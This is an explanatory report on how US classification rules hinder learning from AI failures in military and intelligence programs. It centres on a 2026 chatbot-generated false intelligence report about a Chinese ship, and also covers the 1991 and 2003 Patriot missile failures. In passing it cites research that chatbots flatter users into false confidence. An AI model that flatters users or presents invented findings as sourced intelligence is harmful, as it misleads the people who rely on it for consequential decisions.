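# How classification limits learning from AI failures in military and intelligence programs

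## What classification restricts and what learning from failure needs

Governments classify information, restricting it by law or order, when its release could damage national security. In the United States, classified information covers much of what the armed forces and intelligence agencies do, and only people the government has vetted may see it. In May 2026, the US Department of Defense agreed with eight companies to use their AI tools on classified networks. Some of these tools are versions of products the public also uses. If a tool fails on such a network, only people with clearances may know about it, even if a hospital or bank relies on a model with the same fault. This problem arose in 2026 with a false AI report on a Chinese ship.

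People learn from the failures of other people's systems in several ways, and four depend heavily on information reaching outsiders. In incident reporting, someone who saw a system cause harm or act outside its approved limits tells someone who can act on it. Independent replication means having a test or investigation repeated by people who did not run the original and do not answer to those who did. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that they can find its weaknesses before it is deployed or misused. Publishing near misses means disclosing failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because someone stopped them in time or by luck.

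### How US classification works

American secrecy rules come almost entirely from presidential orders. Congress set rules for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and left most of the rest to the executive branch, as Lauren Harper explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The current rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026, when Michael Thomas described it as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). Thomas directs ISOO, which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives.

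The order, whose text appears in the White House's *21st Century Government*, gives the power to originally classify information to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials who have received it by written delegation. These "original classification authorities" may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include military operations, weapons systems, intelligence methods and, especially relevant to a failed AI system, "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security.

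An official classifies information as Confidential if its release could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official also sets a date for declassification. If no earlier date fits, the default is ten years away, a period that spans several generations of AI models, and the limit in most cases is 25 years.

Most classified documents are produced through derivative classification, in which anyone who summarizes, extracts or reproduces classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. People with a clearance can generally do this. An engineer who writes up a software fault from classified logs therefore has to mark the write-up to match the logs, even though no senior official has decided that the fault itself needs protection.

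Section 4.1 of the order sets three conditions for access to classified information: an agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need-to-know, meaning they need the particular information for official work. A clearance therefore does not give access to everything at its level, so a Navy analyst with a Top Secret clearance has no general right to read about a failed Air Force program.

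Special access programs restrict access further. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only four cabinet secretaries, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and their principal deputies may create one. They may do so if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules for its classification level are not enough. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small". An agency head can limit ISOO's own access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

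### The ban on hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. The White House's 1982 classification order contained nearly the same sentence. On paper, no agency may classify an AI failure to avoid embarrassment.

The words "in order to" make the ban depend on motive, and a record of a failure can be both embarrassing and sensitive. An official who can point to a real vulnerability has a lawful reason to classify the record, whatever their other reasons, and outsiders cannot read the record to judge. People with authorized access may challenge a classification, and the order forbids retribution against them. Members of the public can request a declassification review, but they must know enough about a document to ask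 for it. Final appeals in both processes go to an interagency panel. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting, more than half of which had reached it because an agency missed its deadline to respond.

United States v. Reynolds, a 1953 Supreme Court case, is the best-known example of the problem. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine men died, three of them civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to release. Its chief lawyer told the court that disclosure would hamper national security, the development of secret equipment and "flying safety". The Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three without reading the report, and the widows settled. The ruling established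 the modern state secrets privilege, under which the government may withhold evidence from a court.

In 2000, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report through a website that dealt in old accident records. The report described an engine fire and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The Air Force's investigators had concluded that the aircraft was not safe to fly, because the Air Force had not made the exhaust system modifications that its own technical orders required to reduce the danger of fire. Nobody had given the civilians on board the required emergency briefing.

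The families went back to court and alleged fraud. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, ruling that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read to cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment it carried. That reading is disputable but not absurd, since the B-29 was a front-line bomber in the early Cold War.

Reynolds is only indirect evidence about the ban, because the government relied on a courtroom privilege, 56 years before the present order. If the appeals court was right, the Air Force had a defensible reason to withhold a document that also recorded its own maintenance failure, and section 1.7 would not prevent the same thing today. Nobody outside could weigh that reason against a possible motive to hide the failure until the document surfaced, 47 years after the judgment. The Air Force had ordered the exhausts modified before the crash, so it already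 knew the lesson that was kept from the families and anyone else outside who had to decide whether such flights were safe.

### Overclassification

Officials also classify a great deal of information that needs no protection, and classify other information at a higher level than it needs. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 to address this problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The extent of overclassification is unknown. The last government-wide count of classification decisions dates from 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing these totals because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

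Inspections give a partial view of how well agencies classify documents. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes inspections of 161 classified documents from five agencies, which found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most frequent fault was a missing list of sources, which leaves open whether the document deserved its level, so the 34% should not be read as a rate of overclassification. The findings on classification guides, the manuals that derivative classifiers are supposed to follow, are more telling. Of the nine guides the inspectors examined, eight were deficient, and three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency, none of the employees they interviewed used the guide or even knew that it existed. An employee with a vague guide, or none, has an incentive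 to choose the higher level, because overclassifying a document rarely ends a career the way a leak can.

In a 5 October 2026 memo quoted by ExecutiveGov, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg acknowledged that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and trap "vital data in stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force has 180 days to make a first, limited deployment. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions.

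The figure often cited with the memo comes from a public notice in August that asked industry for ideas. In it, the department reported a hard-copy backlog of roughly 140 million pages, along with high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The page count does not show how many of those pages are overclassified.

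Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation might reduce mislabeling, and that the great majority of information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that a system could misclassify faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece secrets together from many harmless releases. ACME would itself be a classified AI deployment, meaning an AI system that runs on a classified network, uses classified data or serves a classified operation. If it wrongly marked a whole category of safety findings as Secret, few people outside could notice. The department did not immediately answer a question about which models the pilot would use. The rollout had begun by 24 November, according to the Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

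### AI on classified networks

The May 2026 agreements cover SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a young company that builds open models. Until shortly before the agreements, Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network, Valinsky reported in *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (2026). The agreements allow the companies' tools on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle some of the military's most sensitive information. Officials gave little detail about what the tools would do there, according to the Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* (2026).

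Anthropic was absent because of a contract dispute. It wanted terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system, were by then working with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October former officials asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reconsider a ruling in the legal dispute, which they said would "threaten all defense contractors"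 (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

Fewer of the barriers described above apply to failures of GenAI.mil, the department's general chatbot platform, because it is unclassified. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May.

Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to newer suppliers, the military now brings a company onto secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or longer. New models have taken over old tasks within months, so records of how their predecessors failed at those tasks would be useful. Outsiders struggle to learn even the commercial terms, and The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

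### What each way of learning needs

**Section 4.1 of the order limits who can receive an incident report.** An operator who sees a model invent a target can tell a superior and probably the program's own contractor. A rival developer whose model has the same weakness, or the keeper of a public accident database, will usually lack the clearance, the need-to-know or both. The order allows more sharing within the government than its reputation suggests. One agency may pass classified information to another without asking the agency that produced it, unless the originator has marked it as needing permission, and agency heads must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify. But an agency can't ask for information it doesn't know exists, so someone else has to recognize that it needs it. The order also lets an agency head tell uncleared people about an imminent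 threat to life, which would cover a system about to kill someone but hardly a pattern of errors that might matter next year.

**Replication needs the data and the system.** Nobody may take classified information off official premises without authorization, agencies must keep unauthorized people off the networks that hold it, and results drawn from classified inputs must carry the same markings. A team repeating a test must therefore work under conditions the agency sets, which puts the team's independence in question if the agency also ran the first test. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark that will determine which AI models count as having advanced cyber capabilities. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that academic researchers and smaller companies will not be able to learn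 what the threshold is or how consistently officials apply it. She also gave a good argument for secrecy, that an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can detect.

**Red-teaming requires access before anything has gone wrong.** The need-to-know rule is a greater obstacle here than the clearance. Outside testers are useful because they look where the owner did not think to look, but the rule makes the agency decide in advance what information a tester needs. A cleared evaluator (a tester from outside the program who holds the necessary clearance) can avoid this problem if the agency defines the task broadly. In a special access program, officials must also keep the list of people with access short, and each tester adds to it.

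**Publication needs permission.** The nondisclosure agreement binds everyone who saw the event, and officials who leave the government may not take the records with them or order them declassified in order to do so. Removing the obvious secrets may not be enough, because officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the standard. A table of near misses could therefore be classified even if each entry looks harmless. Where the existence of a record is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. Near misses are especially exposed to this because they leave no wreckage and no plaintiffs, whereas the Reynolds widows knew that an aircraft had crashed.

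The order already encourages a partial remedy, the sanitized summary, which gives a finding without its classified details. Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, put the classified part in an addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. But the order does not require anyone to send a sanitized summary to the people who run similar systems elsewhere.

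### Trade secrets and opaque models

Commercial confidentiality is a separate barrier that can look like classification from outside. Only information that the government owns, produces or controls can be classified, so a company's training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) are ordinarily trade secrets. The company can choose to disclose them, but it cannot declassify a government record. Both restrictions can apply to the same test. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* (2026) reported that the June 2026 order subjects federal testing of companies' models to intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, in addition to any classified benchmark. An investigator with every necessary clearance could still need the company's consent to see how a model was trained.

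The other barrier is that the models are opaque. Even developers with full access often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular answer, and a clearance or contract does not change that. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of an opaque model and a secret program a "double black box".

A remedy for one barrier may do nothing about another. Nvidia's agreement with the department centers on its Nemotron models, which are open. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* (2026) notes that outsiders can inspect and modify their architecture. That removes much of the commercial barrier and makes the models' opacity easier to study. If such a model failed in a classified operation, the prompts, the data and the consequences would remain secret. University researchers could still test the public version for the same weakness,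 but only if someone were allowed to tell them what kind of failure to look for.

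## The false AI report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had relied on an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN made the event public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a story based on unnamed sources. Nearly everything outsiders know about the event comes from that story, because later articles mostly retold it.

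### What CNN's sources described

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, started with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) and asked a chatbot about it. According to the Hindustan Times account of CNN's story, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government holdings, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

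CNN had four sources, but not all of them confirmed every part of the story. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* kept most of CNN's source counts, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quoted CNN's central passage word for word.

| Claim | Number of CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
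| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

The quoted passage gives no separate count of sources for the finding that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, the part an AI developer would most want to check. The four sources also may not be independent witnesses. A person "familiar with the episode" could be a planner who watched it happen or an official who heard about it at a briefing, and several people could have heard the same briefing.

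### Chances to catch the error

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error. The manifest intelligence existed before the chatbot answered, so the analyst could have compared the two or called the command in Hawaii. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst tried either. Research from before the disclosure helps explain why people skip such checks. In March, Defense One (2026) described a Wharton study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's answers even when they knew they were wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. Both findings concern chatbot users in general, but veteran intelligence officials made a similar complaint to CNN about younger analysts, according to Ynetnews. They also said that AI was increasing the pressure to produce intelligence quickly.

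The mix of sources may have made the answer look better supported than it was. Agreement between an open source and an intercept is normally a reason for confidence, but here a chatbot made the connection, which could have been false even if both items were accurate. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional discipline of checking information against multiple sources. That would have helped here only if someone had opened the original items, because rereading the chatbot's summary of them would not have been a second check.

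Using AI to format the text as a standard intelligence report then removed a visible clue to its origin. Readers would have recognized a chat transcript, but decision-makers are used to trusting standard reports. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they dug into the report, so it probably carried no label that its readers noticed. A label, or the transcript in an appendix, might have prompted someone to ask about the cargo earlier.

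A supervisor or release officer may also have read the report before it went out, although the published accounts don't mention one. Once it circulated, any recipient could in principle have asked what evidence supported the claim, but classification may have made that harder. Need-to-know rules can let an officer read a conclusion but not the intercepts behind it, so the officer has little choice but to trust whoever did see them.

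Commanders had the last chance to check the report before the operation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the military's early AI targeting work, has said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder quoted him in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article about a different failure in the same war. Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. If he is right, the military has fewer people who can verify intelligence at a time when AI is giving them more to check.

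People caught the error by examining the report when aircraft were already in the air. Why they examined it is unknown. If a standing rule requires officials to re-examine the evidence before they board a foreign ship, then a safeguard worked, though late, and an outsider designing a similar process would copy that rule. If the check happened only because one officer felt uneasy, the military was lucky, and there is no rule to copy. Humans were involved at every stage, so the presence of a human does not explain why they caught the error when they did.

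### What remains unknown

CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A developer that knew its model was involved could test the current version for the same error and warn other customers. Those customers might include civilians, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

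Journalists have suggested which AI tool the analyst may have used. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* listed companies with recent defense agreements, including the maker of Grok. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentioned GenAI.mil but said nobody knew if it was the tool. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so secret intercepts should not have been on it. Claude is another obvious candidate because it was the only model on the classified network until shortly before the May agreements. But "spring" could include the weeks after those agreements, and the analyst may have used a tool on another network or broken the rules.

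The retellings disagree about how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the signals intelligence, while other accounts say it drew on government holdings. If the chatbot had access to a classified database, its owner could change how it retrieves and cites records. If the analyst pasted intercepts into a public chatbot, that would also have been a security breach, and the remedy would start with access controls and training.

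The wording of the prompt could show whether the analyst asked an open question or a leading one. Asking whether a cargo could serve a nuclear weapons program is more leading than asking what the cargo is, because many industrial goods could serve one. With the wording, a researcher could invent a ship and a manifest, put the same question to public models a few hundred times and measure how often they answer wrongly, all without using secret information. The wording would also help settle what kind of error this was. News coverage calls it a hallucination, the usual term for AI output that is plausible but false. However, a model that invents a cargo has a different fault from one that misreads a technical term in a real manifest.

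CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the AFP version in The Straits Times, noted that the ship's destination was missing too. A human analyst might have made the same mistake if the cargo was specialized industrial equipment, but the failure was much cruder if it was furniture. If the cargo were known, a company that uses AI to screen shipments for sanctions violations could add it to its own tests.

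Outsiders do not know who, if anyone, reviewed the report, what they could see or how long they had. The fix would be to add a review step if there was none, or to change the existing one if a reviewer trusted the report because of its format. Knowing which happened would help hospitals and banks where staff sign off on AI-written documents.

Special Operations Command may have investigated the false report thoroughly, or its officers may have withdrawn it without investigating. If investigators established the cause, they could have used a sanitized summary to tell developers what to test without revealing the intercepts. If nobody investigated, the conversation with the chatbot may no longer exist, and even an evaluator with a security clearance would struggle to reconstruct it.

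So much information is missing that the incident fits several diagnoses. In The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, Justin Lynch, a defense specialist at a policy group called the Special Competitive Studies Project, said the analyst had probably used a chatbot for a job it was not designed for. In the same article, Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells models built for the military, argued that general-purpose models suit some military work poorly because they lack training in military doctrine and terminology. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* noted that older, cheaper chatbots make up more answers than recent ones. These diagnoses lead to different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell whether restricting the tool's use, buying a specialized model or buying a newer one would have prevented the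 false report.

### The months before the leak

The United States was bombing Iran by 28 February, so between three and six and a half months passed before CNN's story. Throughout that time, the Department of Defense was expanding its use of AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that leading models go to about three million military and civilian personnel "at all classification levels". It is not public whether the eight companies that signed the May agreements knew about the ship. Their engineers might have asked for better source citations, or for a warning on any report that AI had helped to write.

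In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas described how Democrats in Congress were already pressing the department on whether AI tools had contributed to mistakes in the war. They could point to visible damage, above all the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which UN investigators said killed 157 people. The false report about the ship had caused no visible damage that could prompt similar questions.

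The harm from the delay is hard to judge because no later failure is known to have had the same cause. Some evidence suggests that the lesson did not spread far inside the government either. Officials told CNN for the September story that no single set of rules governed how the military verifies AI-generated information before acting on it. The command may have tightened its own procedures by then, but these officials knew of no common rule that resulted. A reporting program since proposed for the Pentagon would create a formal way to report such events.

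### What a leak can pass on

CNN's story told outsiders how the failure happened. A model linked sources wrongly, an analyst accepted the result, and a second use of AI hid where it came from. Anyone who uses AI to draft official documents can now check for that pattern. Outsiders know even this much only because of the leak. But people who leak classified information risk prosecution, and a journalist protecting them has to leave out details that could identify them. The sources also chose what to tell, and readers cannot judge their motives.

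Unlike most journalists, investigators can preserve the chatbot's logs, rerun the prompt, interview the analyst and the reviewers, and distinguish the cause of the false report from incidental circumstances. They can also address recommendations to officials who have to respond. But if the investigation is classified, the model's developer might never learn the findings.

A leak is also hard to correct as it spreads, because readers have no document to compare it with. CNN had described preparations to board the ship, but Engadget described a near attack on it. The Indian Express split one source's words between two people. The Maritime Executive added that the ship continued its voyage, which is plausible but does not appear in the other accounts. These changes are small, but someone who read the story third-hand could reasonably think it was better supported and more violent than CNN had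 reported.

The Minab strike shows that a single leak can mislead readers about the role of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. According to The Western Journal, Bloomberg later cited officials involved in the military's internal review, who said that outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system, had all contributed. Both accounts may be partly right, since overreliance is a human failing, but a developer who read only the first would have seen no reason to examine the software. For the false report on the Chinese ship, there is no second account from inside a review.

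### Whether such errors were isolated

One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations like this one had not been isolated cases in the intelligence community since AI tools spread through the government. The Maritime Executive attributed this to "sources", which makes the claim look stronger than it is. The source gave no number, so "not isolated" could mean two bad reports or two hundred, and outsiders do not know how many intelligence reports analysts now write with AI.

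The claim is still believable. Chatbots make errors of this kind in ordinary use, the internal tools are reportedly close copies of commercial ones, and the Wharton study suggests that many users will accept the errors. Other false reports are therefore likely somewhere in a workforce this large. This evidence does not show that any of them nearly caused an armed operation, and the source did not claim that.

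Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defense appropriations panels, later wrote of public reports that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs". Their letter cannot count as a second source. The senators have access to secrets and may know more than they can say, but they cited public reports and may have learned of the ship from CNN. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* also pointed out that the material they released did not independently establish the failures.

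### Official responses

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. After the story appeared, a department official told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, citing policy and operational security. The official added that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirms nor denies the event. The department could have a legitimate reason for silence, because confirming the story might reveal to China something about which of its communications the United States intercepts, but confirmation would also be embarrassing.

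On the available evidence, the Department of War has not confirmed the incident, although one article appears to say otherwise. In October The Western Journal carried a Daily Caller News Foundation piece that attributed the account of the false report to "the Department of War". The piece gave no quotation, document or named official to support this, and Lynch, who discussed the ship in it, said he was relying on "public-facing reports". The department might have told this outlet what it refused to tell others, but the attribution is much more likely to be a mistake. The Chinese government has not clearly confirmed the incident either. The analysts Feng interviewed for the state-run Global Times were responding to CNN's story.

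The senators' letter is the most concrete step toward an inquiry. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the records of the ship incident and the Minab strike. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, and those with the right clearances could examine logs that outsiders cannot. The senators also wanted the findings released more openly than usual. According to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), they asked for the same access to any other cases not yet public.

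Briseño (2026) covered the letter on 23 September in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. There is no publicly known reply from Hegseth or Clayton, or any publicly known change of procedure resulting from the false report about the ship. An inspector general can open a classified review without announcing it, so one may already be under way.

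## Patriot missile failures in 1991 and 2003

Outsiders know too little about the false report on the Chinese ship to say which part of the process failed. They know far more about Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system, because governments published parts of their inquiries after its failures in two wars led to the deaths of 31 Americans and Britons. Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. Its software followed rules that programmers had written and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But in 2003 Patriot crews acted on a machine's false identification, as the analyst did in 2026.

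### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit covering the area, never fired at it. The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits government programs for Congress.

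The Army had designed Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and faced Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. Patriot's computer followed a missile by using its speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed radar signals only from a small area around that point, called the range gate, so it could not track a missile outside that area.

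The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, starting from zero when the crew switched the system on. To get a time in seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary numbers cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third. The digits run 0.000110011001100 and so on without end, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a teaching text, gives the part cut off as about 0.000000095. The error after 100 hours follows from two multiplications:

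- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO put a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 meters per second, which is roughly 575 meters in 0.34 seconds. GAO's table gives 687 meters for the same interval, which implies a speed of about 2,000 meters per second, and GAO did not explain the difference. A Florida State University course page uses the lower speed.

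| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate in GAO's table (meters) | Shift at 1,676 meters per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The discrepancy does not affect the outcome. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width or more, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours.

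A larger gap in GAO's explanation is that the clock error alone should have been harmless, as Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software shortens both pulse times by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimeters.

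Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, inquired further and found the missing step. During the Gulf deployment, programmers had added a more accurate conversion of clock time to help Patriot cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The software was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained.

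An engineer who read only GAO's account would check the precision of a system's clock, but one who also read Skeel's would look for fixes made in some places and not in others, a more common hazard in old software. GAO's staff had read the relevant code and rerun the key calculations, but their published account left out the partial fix. Skeel noticed the omission because GAO had published enough numbers for an outsider to check. A University of Texas page on rounding disasters now tells students that GAO's report has "less than the full story" and refers them to his article.

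### The warning from Israel

Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to the Patriots they controlled. American commanders also had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared an unplanned shutdown. The first evidence of the fault therefore came from Israeli data, which the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

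The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the same data implied that after 20 hours it would reach 50% and the system would be unable to track targets. GAO found that Army officials had not made this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. They nevertheless confirmed the loss of accuracy, changed the software and released the corrected version on 16 February.

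On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how many hours were too many. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero, so a crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have protected itself without new software. The corrected version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

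An Associated Press investigation, printed in The Seattle Times as *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), gives a slightly different sequence. According to Army documents, the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. That fits GAO's date if the tape took two days to move within the country. The investigation also reported that technicians did not alert operators, which conflicts with GAO's account of the 21 February message unless the Army did not count that vague message as an alert. In both accounts, the crew never received a usable time limit.

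Israel's warning traveled through military channels, and an Army memo of 20 February that described the correction was classified. Neither restriction is known to have slowed the fix. The responsible office had the data, understood the fault well enough to correct it and released new software in five days, but it did not tell crews how many hours they could safely run the system. Keeping the fault from the public was defensible, because an announcement that Patriots could not track missiles after 20 hours of continuous use could have encouraged Iraq to attack batteries that had been running for days. But the office could have given crews the limit without announcing it publicly.

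*Machine Failing* (2024), an analysis of military software accidents, attributes the failure to a disconnect between the Army's operators and the contractors who wrote the software. Such a disconnect would explain why developers assumed short running times. It is a less convincing explanation for why the project office kept that assumption after seeing data from a system that had run for eight hours.

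The clock error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but a correct clock might not have saved the 28 people who died. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### How the Dhahran findings became public

By May 1991 Army investigators had told The New York Times that a computer failure was to blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. In its public statement in June, the Army did not mention that briefly switching off the computer might have prevented the failure. But Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the director of the Army Staff, acknowledged in an internal memo of 14 June that a shutdown would have reduced the risk. The Associated Press obtained the memo through a Freedom of Information Act request, and The Seattle Times printed the AP's story in August.

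Howard Wolpe, who chaired a House investigations subcommittee, asked GAO to review the case. GAO's staff interviewed people at the project office, examined the machine instructions that caused the error, and intercepted simulated Scuds at the Army's test facility. GAO released the report on 27 February 1992, a year and two days after the attack.

With this material, engineers elsewhere could reproduce the error on a calculator, test their own systems for longer than they expected anyone to run them, and state limits in hours when they warned users. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appeared only after long operation. Outside engineers did not need to know how Patriot distinguished Scuds from aircraft, which would have been far more useful to an enemy.

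### The Tornado shootdown

Patriot's main task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile while the aircraft was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado and killed both crew members.

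The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's findings. Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly reply to an electronic challenge. Its programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

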